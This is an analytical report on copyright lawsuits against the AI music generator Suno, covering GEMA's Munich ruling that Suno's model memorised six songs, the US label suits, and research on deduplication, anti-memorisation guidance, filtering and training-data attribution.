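The labels also allege that Suno obtained the recordings illegally by stream-ripping, which means saving music that YouTube offers only for streaming. YouTube conceals the address of each media file with a rolling cipher, a code that it changes periodically, and the labels say Suno used downloading tools to get past it. American law forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and the labels' claim under that law doesn't depend on what Suno's model produces.

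In 2024 Suno described its training data as nearly all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, and said it had respected paywalls and password protections. On 20 October 2026 it admitted using the tool YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube for training, but denied that this was unlawful. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) lists Suno's defences, which include fair use, licence and the argument that any copying was too slight to count. Suno also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

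The new lawsuit extends the dispute to Suno's current v6 models, which Suno launched on 9 September 2026 to replace all its earlier ones. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that Suno retrained the models from scratch and that, according to Shulman, they contain no data from Universal or Sony. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports the labels' allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno denies this and says it used licensed music, its users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

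Users' creations are one possible route. People made songs with earlier versions of Suno, which had trained on unlicensed recordings. If one of those songs contained Berry's chorus and Suno used it to train v6, the new model could learn the chorus without processing a recording by Berry, even if Suno retrained from scratch. However, v6 would probably learn much less about the chorus from a few such songs than from hundreds of covers, so it could copy hits less often than v3 did even if the labels are right. The 2024 exhibits came from earlier models, so they don't show how often v6 copies hits.

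On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second case until the judge decides whether training was fair use in the first. The same day, Judge Saylor gave the parties until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A fair use ruling in that case is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

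In April 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss the claim that Udio had circumvented technical protections (Law360, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*). The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not decide whether Udio did so. In July Sony sued Udio again, over thousands more recordings, after the court had refused to let it expand the first case (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*). By then Sony was the only major label without a Udio deal (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

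### The Presley and Eminem suits

Two lawsuits filed against Suno on 6 November 2026 in the Northern District of California focus more on what the service produces. Elvis Presley's estate, music publishers and other rights holders filed one (case 3:26-cv-13398). Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated, which control rights in many of Eminem's songs, filed the other (3:26-cv-13399). According to Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes*, the plaintiffs allege that Suno generates tracks that imitate Presley's voice and copy Eminem's lyrics, even though it officially refuses requests that name an artist.

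*Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that names ChatGPT-6 as its author, counts 859 compositions in the Presley suit and 269 in the Eminem suit. The 859 include songs by other artists, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". The Presley publishers allege that Suno copied their songs when it assembled its training data, trained its models and generated tracks.

The estate's claim over Presley's voice rests on Tennessee law, including the state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which covers simulated voices. The claim could succeed even if a track copies no song. The estate also argues against technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, not just against individual tracks. That argument may be difficult to apply to Suno, which can imitate many singers but is mainly used to make new songs.

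If the claimants typed in the Eminem lyrics themselves, the tracks show only that Suno's filters did not block them. If Suno's lyric tool produced the lyrics in response to a description, that would be strong evidence that the tool had memorised them, and users could receive Eminem's words without knowing it.

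## The German ruling that Suno's model contains six songs

Unlike the American record companies, the German collecting society GEMA manages songwriters' rights, so it could sue over the melodies. On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in GEMA's favour in case 42 O 763/25. It found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained six songs.

The six songs are Kristina Bach's German pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". The claim covered only the music, not any recording or the lyrics, which GEMA's testers had typed in themselves.

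Suno did not dispute that it had taken all six songs from YouTube and trained on them, so nobody had to infer this from the outputs. Suno's design is unpublished, but according to the facts set out in the judgment, the two versions combine a token model with a diffusion model.

### GEMA's test

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a short description of the style. They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. For each song, they entered the same prompt repeatedly and submitted one output.

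| Song | Style description | Identical prompts | Rate if one prompt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 0.6% |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 0.8% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 7.1% |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 8.3% |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 12.5% |
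| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 25% |

GEMA used the same style description for both Alphaville songs and changed only the lyrics and titles, so the two come close to a controlled comparison. Each output still matched the tune of its own song, which general patterns of 1980s synth pop can't explain.

If one prompt produces a copy with probability p, the chance of at least one copy in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suno's free service allowed ten tracks a day, or five prompts at two tracks each. The chance of getting at least one copy from a day's five prompts would have been 3% for "Atemlos" (p = 1/176) and 76% for "Mambo No. 5" (p = 1/4).

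These rates are very rough, because each rests on a single success. Even if the true rate for "Atemlos" were 1/176, a tester who made 176 attempts would have a 37% chance of getting no copy. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 176 attempts runs from about 0.01% to 3%, and the interval for one success in four attempts runs from about 0.6% to 81%.

GEMA's choice of examples could also have pushed the figures up or down. GEMA said it had received other infringing versions of the six songs and submitted only the clearest. If so, the true rates were higher. But if its testers stopped as soon as they had a good copy, the figures are probably too high. With a true rate of 5%, testers who stopped at the first copy and divided one by their number of attempts would report about 16% on average. Six copies from all 338 prompts is 1.8% of prompts, or 0.9% of tracks.

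GEMA entered 3,779 prompts, and the judges disregarded 3,441 of them because they did not concern the six songs. That was reasonable for deciding whether the model contained these songs. But a copying rate calculated from the remaining 338 prompts could be too high, because GEMA may have sued over the songs that Suno copied best.

These figures don't measure the risk for a musician who writes new lyrics, because every prompt tested in the case contained the words of a hit. They are more relevant to people who use Suno to make covers. GEMA pointed to YouTube tutorials on making such covers, while Suno denied that entering an existing song's lyrics was a normal use of its service.

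### How the judges compared the music

The judges played the six songs and the six outputs at a hearing on 9 March 2026. They also used transcriptions and reports from experts hired by each side, but they refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. The legal test was whether an average listener would recognise creative elements of the original in the output, and the judges counted themselves as average listeners.

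Some of the matches were very close. In the "Forever Young" output, the main verse melody differed from the original by one auxiliary note and the chorus by one tied note, although the beat was twice as fast. The judges found a counterpart for every note in the verse of "Big in Japan". The "Atemlos" output had the original's key, tempo and four-part structure. Its chorus phrases also ended on the same minor chord as the original's, where a German pop song would normally return to a major one.

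Other matches relied more on rhythm. The chorus of the "Rasputin" output had the original's rhythm, but its melody sounded more like a lower harmony part. In the "Daddy Cool" verse, the answering phrases had the same rhythm but not all the same notes. These matches are weaker evidence of copying because the lyrics GEMA supplied could account for part of the rhythm. The judges said "Daddy Cool" was recognisable, but they used the phrase "no doubt" only for the other five songs.

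The verse of "Rasputin" also resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", so Suno's model could have learned the verse from recordings of that song. The judges relied on the way the verse led into a chorus that the folk song doesn't have. The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" repeats a short phrase over a bass that alternates between two notes, and a tune that simple is easier to match by chance. The low number of prompts may therefore be weaker evidence of how strongly the model had memorised the song.

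In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA describes Suno's outputs as so similar to the originals "as to be indistinguishable". The judges' comparison does not support this. It lists missing introductions, changed chords and simplified instrumental parts, which make the outputs more like close covers.

### From an output to a copy inside the model

Suno had trained on the songs, and its outputs contained long stretches of the original tunes even though the prompts contained no music. The judges reasoned that these matches were too long and complex to be chance, so the model must have stored the songs.

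Suno argued that the similarities came from GEMA's prompts, which narrowed the possibilities by supplying complete lyrics, whose syllables and stresses shape a melody. The judges accepted that words affect rhythm, but pointed out that a composer could set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. They called GEMA's inputs "simple, open-ended prompts" in the unofficial English version posted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

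They also held that entering the same prompt repeatedly does not steer the output, because the probabilities are the same every time. That is correct, but repetition gives a tester more tracks to choose from, which makes short chance matches more likely. It makes no practical difference for long matches. As a rough guide, if each note had three equally likely options, a 25-note phrase would match by chance about once in 850 billion attempts (3²⁵).

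Suno also argued that its model's parameters had too little room for even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, since the case concerned six songs. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, so a model with room for just 0.1% of them could still hold at least 10,000, far more than the six at issue.

Suno also asked why the model would have stored these six songs in particular. The judges did not require GEMA to explain this, but they cited research that links memorisation to repetition in the training data. Suno gave a similar explanation when it told the court that its training data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthen the statistical link between details such as the title or lyrics and the music. A prompt with the same details then tends to produce similar music.

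The judges considered one output per song sufficient because the model's core is deterministic. The same input always produces the same probabilities, and the only random step is picking from them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a token model gives some probability to almost any melody, including melodies it never trained on. The better evidence of storage is that the original tune appeared within a few hundred attempts, whereas producing it by chance would have taken billions.

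Suno asked for an expert opinion on whether the model stored the songs. The judges refused, partly because they saw it as a legal question whether a model's parameters can count as a copy, and partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. But whether an output proves storage is also a factual question. An expert with access to the model could have tested it, for example by measuring how probable the model made each original melody, with newer songs as a control. The closest matches are convincing without such a test, but it would have been useful for "Daddy Cool".

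The judges also cited the study by Roh and colleagues, which found that Suno could closely reproduce a song even from nonsense lyrics with similar sounds, rhymes and rhythm. This suggests that the sound of the words can be enough to make the model reproduce a stored melody.

The judges still had to decide whether a melody stored in this way is legally a copy. EU law covers reproduction "in any manner and in any form", and German courts require a physical fixation that people can perceive, with a device if necessary. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still counts as a copy of the music. They also compared it to a type of JPEG that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file, and said it likewise does not matter that a song is spread over many parameters or that no single parameter means anything alone.

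Suno objected that nobody has a "parameter player" to read a song out of the model. The judges replied that Suno's own music generator makes the songs audible.

The comparison with MP3 is imperfect, because an MP3 plays the same recording every time, while Suno may have needed up to 176 prompts to produce a recognisable version of a song. The judges said that copyright law does not require a copy to be repeatable. Sheet music may be a better comparison, because it leaves out the singer's voice and the sound of the instruments but is still a copy of the composition. GEMA sued only over compositions.

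The judges made this finding under German law. They did not decide whether a model's weights contain copies under American law, because the audio files that Suno had made for training were enough to settle that part of the case.

### Text and data mining

Suno relied on the text and data mining exception, which permits copying for automated analysis. The judges found that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to prepare training data, because they serve the analysis, but not a memorised song that remains in the finished model. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) describes a memorised song as "an end result, not a preparatory step".

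The judges added that if current methods can't prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. Read literally, this could make training on a million songs unlawful because the model might memorise a few. It is also hard to reconcile with their later remark that not all models memorise their training data. The court's orders concern only the six songs, so a higher court could uphold them without adopting this broad rule.

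The exception also failed because it applies only to works that the developer accessed lawfully. Suno had used stream-ripping, and the judges held that YouTube's rolling cipher protects the music against downloading. The cipher counted as protection even though Suno had got past it, because a law against breaking protections would have no purpose if it covered only unbreakable ones.

A developer that bought its training recordings would avoid this second problem but not the first. The judges did not need to decide whether GEMA or YouTube had validly reserved the right to mine the songs.

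### Fair use in a German court

Suno trained its models in the United States, where the German exception does not apply. The judges still accepted jurisdiction over the training, under a German law that lets collecting societies bring related claims against the same infringer in one court. Only collecting societies can do this, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), so a record label could not.

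The judges then applied American law themselves and decided all four fair use factors against Suno. On the purpose of the use, they found that Suno's service was commercial and that its outputs, like the originals, were for listening. They also counted the stream-ripping against Suno. On the nature of the works, they found the songs highly creative. On the amount taken, they noted that Suno had copied whole songs and that recognisable versions had reached the public. On the effect on the market, they found that users could listen to the outputs instead of the originals.

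Their estimate of market harm is the weakest part of this analysis. They noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 and concluded that the effect would be significant even if only one input in 176 produced a copy. If every visitor had entered one prompt, that rate would give about 12,500 copies. But GEMA measured that rate by entering the full lyrics of a hit, and most visitors presumably typed something else. If 1% of visitors had entered a hit's lyrics once (an invented figure), the average rate of 1.8% would give about 400 copies.

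Two American judges had ruled in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Munich judges considered both cases different from theirs because neither involved outputs that reproduced substantial parts of the books. The judge in *Bartz* had said that infringing outputs would make it "a different case". In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract the text had produced no more than about 50 words.

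The Munich ruling is therefore less of a break with American law than it may seem, but it does not bind American judges. Suno told the court that any infringing outputs were extremely rare and did not change the purpose of its training. The Munich judges rejected this argument because such outputs were central to their case. An American judge looking at 60,000 recordings might give more weight to how rarely the model reproduces them.

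### Who is responsible for the outputs

Suno argued that GEMA had made the copies itself by entering the lyrics, in breach of Suno's terms of use. The judges held Suno responsible because it had chosen the training data, designed the model and trained it until it memorised the songs. They reasoned that a user who enters a simple prompt only triggers the copying, while the model determines the music. They also refused Suno the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's material.

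This is only partly reassuring for users. The judges decided who makes the copy when Suno generates a track, but not what happens when a musician releases it, which is a separate use of the song.

GEMA lost one claim because of the 176 prompts. It argued that Suno was infringing the right to make the songs available to the public, which applies when people can get a work at a time and place of their choosing. The judges held that someone who may need 176 attempts can't get the song at a time of their choosing. GEMA could have strengthened its case with the additional copies it said it had received, but it never submitted them.

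The judges instead upheld the claim under a broader right to communicate a work to the public. The failed claim required reliable access to the songs, but under the broader right it was enough that anyone who registered with Suno had a chance of getting them.

Morrison Foerster expects the judges' treatment of the repeated prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

### What the court ordered

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in a model in Germany, offering such a model to the German public, and producing outputs like those GEMA had submitted. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

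Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used the songs and how much revenue it earned from them, and it is liable for damages that the court has not yet calculated. These two orders exclude the Alphaville songs because only two of the songs' three writers had signed agreements with GEMA for the case. That was enough for an order to stop but not for a claim to damages.

The storage order could be much harder to comply with than the order on outputs. A filter might stop users from receiving "Forever Young", but the song would still be in the model. If the song's traces are spread over many parameters, Suno could not delete it like a file and might have to retrain the model or move it off German servers. Suno told the court in April 2026 that it no longer kept any model weights in Germany, but the judges disregarded this because Suno had raised it too late.

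The ruling's effect on Suno's current service is uncertain. The evidence concerned versions 3.5 and 4, which v6 has since replaced. GEMA would probably need new evidence to show that v6 contains the songs.

Enforcing the American part of the order is also likely to be difficult. The judges noted that a country may enforce a judgment abroad only with the other country's consent. Within Germany, GEMA can enforce the four orders during an appeal, but it must first put up €150,000 in security for each.

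### How much the six songs prove

The best argument against treating models as stores of copyrighted works predates the Suno ruling. In *Persistence of memorization*, a November 2025 post on TechnoLlama, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz argues that memorisation is rare, often requires prompts designed to extract training data, and mostly affects items that appear many times in that data. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicates. He concludes that the possibility of memorisation does not prove that a model has memorised a particular work, and that a claimant should have to show that the model can reproduce it.

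GEMA did that quite convincingly for five songs and less so for "Daddy Cool". All six are hits with many recordings and uploads, the kind of song Guadamuz would expect a model to memorise. His argument therefore does little to undermine the findings about these songs. It is a better reason not to extend those findings to millions of others, although laboratory experiments suggest that specific prompts matter as well as repetition.

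GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, drew a much broader conclusion, saying that AI systems were "clearly storing significant quantities of almost complete works" and that recent research suggested there were many more to be found. Six famous songs aren't enough to establish how many others Suno's model contains, and the case provides no evidence about songs with only one recording, like the invented "Gravel Tuesday".

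### Lyrics in ChatGPT and photographs in Stable Diffusion

The same Munich chamber had reached a similar conclusion on 11 November 2025 in GEMA's case against OpenAI, which concerned the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out chance because the texts were so long and complex. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the judges also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the user who had entered a simple prompt.

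The inference is easier to check with lyrics, because anyone can compare two texts word by word. In the Suno case, the prompt already contained the lyrics, and the evidence of memorisation was the melody. The judges therefore had to decide how much of the music those lyrics could explain, and whether a changed melody was still recognisable.

The High Court in London came to a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. The court found that the model's weights did not store copies of the training images, according to PPC Land (2026). It therefore rejected Getty's claim that the model was itself an "infringing copy" imported into Britain, as Simmons & Simmons explain.

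The rulings conflict less directly than they may appear to. The London court made a finding about one image model under British law, while the Munich court compared six outputs from a music model with songs that Suno admitted using. Another court could accept both that Stable Diffusion had not stored Getty's photographs and that Suno's model had stored "Forever Young".

Neither ruling settles what is true of AI models in general. Somepalli and colleagues generated images with a version of Stable Diffusion, and a small share of them closely resembled training images. A model can store a few items and not others, so it makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a particular song than to ask about models as a whole.

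### Appeals and related cases

The Suno judgment is a first-instance ruling and was not final when the court issued it. Suno disagreed with it and was considering an appeal, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court against the ruling on lyrics, and that court could reconsider whether memorisation counts as copying. In England, the Court of Appeal scheduled Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026.

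The EU Court of Justice may decide the question for all member states. In *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over Gemini's training and outputs, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains. The case concerns both memorisation and the text and data mining exception. An advocate general, who advises the court's judges, was due to give an opinion on 3 September 2026. Suno asked the Munich judges to refer its case to the EU court, but they declined because they considered the existing case law clear enough.

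Suno also faces a lawsuit in Copenhagen, which the Danish collecting society Koda filed in November 2025 over the use of Danish songs.

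## Whether safeguards and licences reduce copying

The Munich judges said the text and data mining exception would not cover training on copyrighted works if current methods could not prevent memorisation. How well prevention works therefore matters to courts as well as musicians. A developer can change the training data, steer the model while it generates, or filter requests and finished tracks. Researchers have published few tests of these measures on music, and none that shows how often a service like Suno still returns a copy.

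### Removing repeats and mixing tracks

Experiments on text and image models have linked copying to repetition in the training data, so an obvious remedy is to delete duplicates before training. Francisco Messina and colleagues write in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* that this is effective for image generators but requires costly retraining. When the developers checked music generators for copying, they did not compare the same model trained with and without duplicates.

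The MixAudio audit doesn't show that duplicate recordings caused the copying, or that deduplication would reduce it. Of the 32 copies it found, 31 matched recordings that were in the catalogue twice, but its search could easily have missed copies of recordings that appeared only once.

The benefit also depends on what counts as a repeat. Stable Audio's developers searched for repeats with CLAP, which can match two uploads of Pickett's "Gravel Tuesday" but would usually miss a cover. Deleting the extra upload makes the model less likely to learn Pickett's performance. It helps Alder less, because each remaining cover gives the model another chance to learn his tune.

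A version-matching model could find the covers, but in a large collection it would also link many unrelated songs. If a developer compared ten million recordings with one another, using a detector that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in ten million, each recording would get one false match on average, and about 63% would get at least one. The developer would have to delete a lot of original music, or set a stricter threshold and leave more covers in.

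Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each song in the training data. That copy is the only item that matches the song's full lyrics, so deduplication should reduce copying more for general requests than for prompts that contain published lyrics.

Another approach alters the training recordings. MusicLDM's developers mixed pairs of tracks in time with the beat to train their text-to-music diffusion model. Modrzejewski and colleagues list this as an early proposal for reducing memorisation. In its simplest form, mixing replaces recordings a and b with wa + (1 − w)b, where w is between 0 and 1. Lining up the beats keeps the mixture musical, so the model doesn't learn to produce clashing rhythms.

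Training on mixtures of two recordings gives the model fewer chances to learn either one exactly. But an equal mixture of "Gravel Tuesday" and another waltz still contains the whole of Alder's melody. If a hit is mixed with hundreds of different songs, the model may still learn it because it appears in every mixture. Mixing would also be awkward for a lyrics-to-song model, since two singers would be singing different words at once.

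### Training only on licensed music

A licence lets a developer use a recording, but it doesn't change the training process, which rewards the model for predicting the recording accurately. That is how a model trained on a fully licensed catalogue could produce the copies found in the MixAudio audit.

Licensed collections could even make memorisation more likely, because they tend to be smaller. The experiments on TANGO and on photographs of faces suggest that models copy more when the collection is small, although a curated catalogue may make up for this by containing fewer repeats. MusicGen's developers used about 20,000 hours of licensed music. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the developers of another generator, Qwen-Music, report using more than five million hours but do not say where the music came from.

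Training only on licensed music is the most reliable way to protect the owners of unlicensed songs, because a model can't memorise a song it never trained on. This works only if the developer can keep unlicensed songs out, and sites for openly licensed audio may contain commercial recordings that the uploader had no right to share. The developers of Stable Audio 3 used a program to find Freesound recordings that resembled music, had a content-detection company check them, and removed those the company identified as copyrighted. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the collection is free of copyrighted material.

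Songs are harder to keep out of training data than recordings are. A label might license a live album on which one of its singers performs "Gravel Tuesday", and the model could learn Alder's tune without his or Pickett's agreement. The developer would need a separate licence for the composition, and if Alder had a co-writer with another publisher, one publisher's permission might not be enough.

Training on synthetic music doesn't necessarily prevent copying. Muse, an open song generator, was trained on a licensed collection of synthetic songs. If the system that generates such a collection has memorised a melody, it can reproduce the melody in those songs, and the new model can learn it from them.

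A licence to train on songs may not cover producing copies of them. If a licensed model reproduced Alder's chorus for a stranger, what he could do about it would depend on the terms his publisher had accepted.

### Steering a model away from its training data

Anti-memorisation guidance acts during generation, so a developer can add it to a finished diffusion model without retraining. Researchers devised it for images, and Messina and colleagues adapted it to Stable Audio Open. The guidance adds a check to every step in which the model removes noise:

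1. The program estimates the finished audio by removing all the predicted noise at once: z₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε) / √ᾱₜ. Here zₜ is the current noisy block, ε is the predicted noise, and ᾱₜ sets how much of the music remains at step t.
2. It decodes this estimate into sound and uses CLAP to find the most similar training clip.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity s between the CLAP embeddings of the estimate and that clip.
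4. If s is above a threshold, which varied between 0.4 and 0.5 in the experiment, it changes the predicted noise from ε to ε + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ before taking the step.

The three added terms move the output away from the training clip in different ways. Despecification guidance, g₁ = −a[ε(zₜ, y) − ε(zₜ)], weakens the influence of the prompt y. The bracket is the noise predicted with the prompt minus the noise predicted without it. Stable Audio Open normally multiplies this difference by 7 to make the music follow the prompt. The value of a rises with the similarity s, up to a limit of 6. At s = 0.69, a is about 4.1, which cuts the multiplier from 7 to 2.9.

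Caption deduplication guidance, g₂ = −b[ε(zₜ, y′) − ε(zₜ)], steers generation away from y′, the caption of the closest training clip. It targets clips that the model has learned to associate with a repeated caption. The program limits b so that a + b never exceeds 6.

Dissimilarity guidance, g₃ = c√(1 − ᾱₜ) ∇s, reduces the similarity directly. The gradient ∇s points in the direction that would raise the similarity fastest. Adding g₃ to the predicted noise makes the program remove that change from the music. The researchers set the guidance strength, c, to 1,000 after some trial and error.

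The researchers tested the method on 6,000 music and sound-effect recordings from Stable Audio Open's training data. They sorted the recordings into 60 groups of similar recordings and took one from the densest part of each group, where they expected memorisation to be most likely. They then generated audio from the captions of those 60 recordings. The table shows average scores, including similarity measured with MERT, an embedding model trained on music.

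| Guidance | Similarity to training clips (CLAP) | Similarity to training clips (MERT) | Match with the prompt (CLAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Despecification only | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Caption deduplication only | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Dissimilarity only | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

Dissimilarity guidance accounted for nearly all of the drop in CLAP similarity. Adding the other two lowered it by only another 0.01, but reduced the match with the prompt from 0.20 to 0.14. Overall, the match with the prompt fell by more than half, which contradicts the second part of the abstract's claim that the method works "without compromising audio fidelity or semantic alignment". For example, a user who asks for a slow waltz might get a song that avoids copying but no longer fits the request.

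Three of the four automatic scores for sound quality improved and one got slightly worse, but the researchers report no listening test. The improvement surprised them, and they suggest that the unguided outputs were repetitive and that guidance made them more varied.

The drop in CLAP similarity also exaggerates the benefit, because dissimilarity guidance works by lowering that score. On MERT, a more independent measure, similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The weaker match to the caption may be partly an artefact of CLAP too. CLAP places a clip close to its own caption, so steering an output away from the clip tends to steer it away from the caption.

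The developers of Stable Audio Open listened to the closest outputs for anything a listener would call a copy, and heard none beyond simple sounds. This is compatible with the findings of Messina and colleagues, who treated high similarity as a sign of memorisation and didn't count copies. In the densest part of a group, many training clips resemble one another, so an output could score high for similarity without copying any of them.

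The researchers give one example that looks more like copying. They compared short windows of the output with windows of the original Freesound recording, and the best matches came at almost the same moments in both. This alignment disappeared with guidance. The example suggests that the model can sometimes follow a training clip closely, which the developers' check could have missed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

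Guidance can avoid only the copies its detector recognises. CLAP is poor at recognising a tune in a new arrangement, so the program might fail to detect a re-created "Gravel Tuesday" at every step. A version-matching model could replace CLAP, but Messina and colleagues did not test one. They also searched just 6,000 recordings, whereas Suno would have to search tens of millions repeatedly for each track. Token models would need a different method because they have no predicted noise to adjust.

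### Filters on requests, uploads and finished tracks

Commercial services can also refuse or change a request before it reaches the model. In August 2026, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that when a prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics. Suno also works with outside companies, including Audible Magic and Musixmatch, to screen uploaded audio and lyrics.

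Suno says it also left artists' names out of the descriptions used in training. This could make the model less likely to connect a name with a voice if the name gets past the filter. It does little about lyrics, and the American labels got their "Johnny B. Goode" tracks without naming Chuck Berry.

A lyric filter could therefore prevent many of the copies that outsiders have documented. Every prompt behind the six songs in the Munich case contained published lyrics, and so did most of the American labels' prompts. Such a filter needs a list of protected lyrics, which may not include an independent song like "Gravel Tuesday". If the song is listed, the filter could stop Alder from making a demo of it unless he can prove that he wrote it. Modrzejewski and colleagues also report that users can evade lyric filters. Suno's statement includes no figures for how many prompts its filters block or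 miss.

A filter that checks lyrics against a list also leaves the memorised melody in the model. So it does not protect a musician who writes original lyrics but gets a copied melody, because those lyrics match nothing on the list.

When a user uploads an existing recording, an audio fingerprint can usually identify it. Screening is harder when someone hums Alder's chorus into a voice memo, which Suno's v6 accepts, because the hummed melody has none of the fine acoustic detail of Pickett's recording.

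Checking the finished track would be a more direct safeguard, since it could catch a copy whatever the prompt was. But a check designed to detect copied recordings would miss many of the copies that matter most to songwriters. For example, a fingerprint of Alphaville's recording would probably not match the "Forever Young" output in the Munich case, although the judges easily recognised the song.

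Version-matching and melody-aware models are better suited to this, but they produce too many false matches when they search a large catalogue. A service could reduce the problem by using the lyrics to choose which songs to check. If a user's verse partly matched "Gravel Tuesday", the service could compare the track with that song alone. A detector that wrongly matches 6% of unrelated pairs would then flag only about 6 of every 100 original tracks it checked. This wouldn't help when the model copies a tune without its lyrics.

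In August, Suno announced plans to use fingerprinting for a different purpose. Fingerprints and watermarks would help other platforms recognise songs made with Suno. These tools can show that Suno generated a waltz without showing that the chorus is Alder's. Shulman describes them as resistant to tampering, but Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a benchmark in which watermarks were hardest to preserve when a neural encoder and decoder compressed and rebuilt the audio.

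### Tracing an output to the songs that influenced it

If a generator can't avoid using other people's music, it might at least be possible to identify and credit those musicians. Training data attribution is meant to measure how much each training song contributed to an output. Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI, part of the group that owns Sony Music, developed an attribution method for a music generator in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*. They trained a diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music.

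Retraining the model without each of the 115,000 songs in turn would be impractical. Machine unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting a trained model to partly remove the influence of a chosen item. Unlearning every song in turn would still take 115,000 rounds for each output.

The researchers reversed the procedure by making the model unlearn the output and then checking which training songs it had become worse at predicting. The score of song i is L(song i, θ′) − L(song i, θ₀), where L is the prediction error, θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ′ is the set after unlearning. The method assumes that influence works in both directions, so that a song with a high score is one that helped to produce the output.

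Increasing the error on the output could damage everything else the model has learned. To limit this, the researchers updated the weights from θ₀ to θ′ = θ₀ + (1/N) F⁻¹∇L(output, θ₀), where N is the number of training tracks. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that most increases the error on the output. F, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly the model's predictions on the training data depend on each weight. Multiplying by its inverse makes smaller changes to the weights that matter most for other music.

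The researchers tested the method on 40 varied training tracks by having the model unlearn each one, then ranking all 115,000 tracks by score. With the best settings, the unlearned track came first essentially every time, but the results depended heavily on the settings. In one version, the unlearned track's average rank was about 6,616, largely because the program padded short tracks with silence and the model unlearned the silence too. Excluding the silence from the unlearning step solved the problem.

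The 100 highest-scoring tracks had an average CLAP similarity of 0.66 to the unlearned track, compared with 0.26 for the 100 lowest-scoring tracks, so the method tends to pick out tracks that sound like the unlearned one. The 0.66 is also close to the 0.69 for Stable Audio Open's unguided outputs, which is another reason to doubt that those outputs were generally copies. However, the two studies may have used different versions of CLAP.

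Finding an unlearned training track is the easiest case, equivalent to tracing an output that exactly duplicates one song. Most outputs draw on many songs, and nobody knows which ones. The researchers generated 16 two-minute tracks and compared their method's scores with those of four other methods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.56 with a method that compares activity inside the model, 0.46 with CLAP, 0.32 with CLEWS and 0.11 with another method that uses the model's internals. The methods therefore give different results, but this comparison can't establish which is right. A better test would be to retrain the model without the highest-scoring songs and check whether the output changes.

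The computing time required is a further obstacle. For each output, unlearning took about 20 minutes on one high-end Nvidia processor, and scoring all the training tracks took about five hours on eight of them, or 40 processor-hours. Doing this for an estimated seven million Suno files a day would occupy nearly 12 million such processors around the clock. That estimate is based on a collection of only 115,000 tracks, and Suno has trained on tens of millions.

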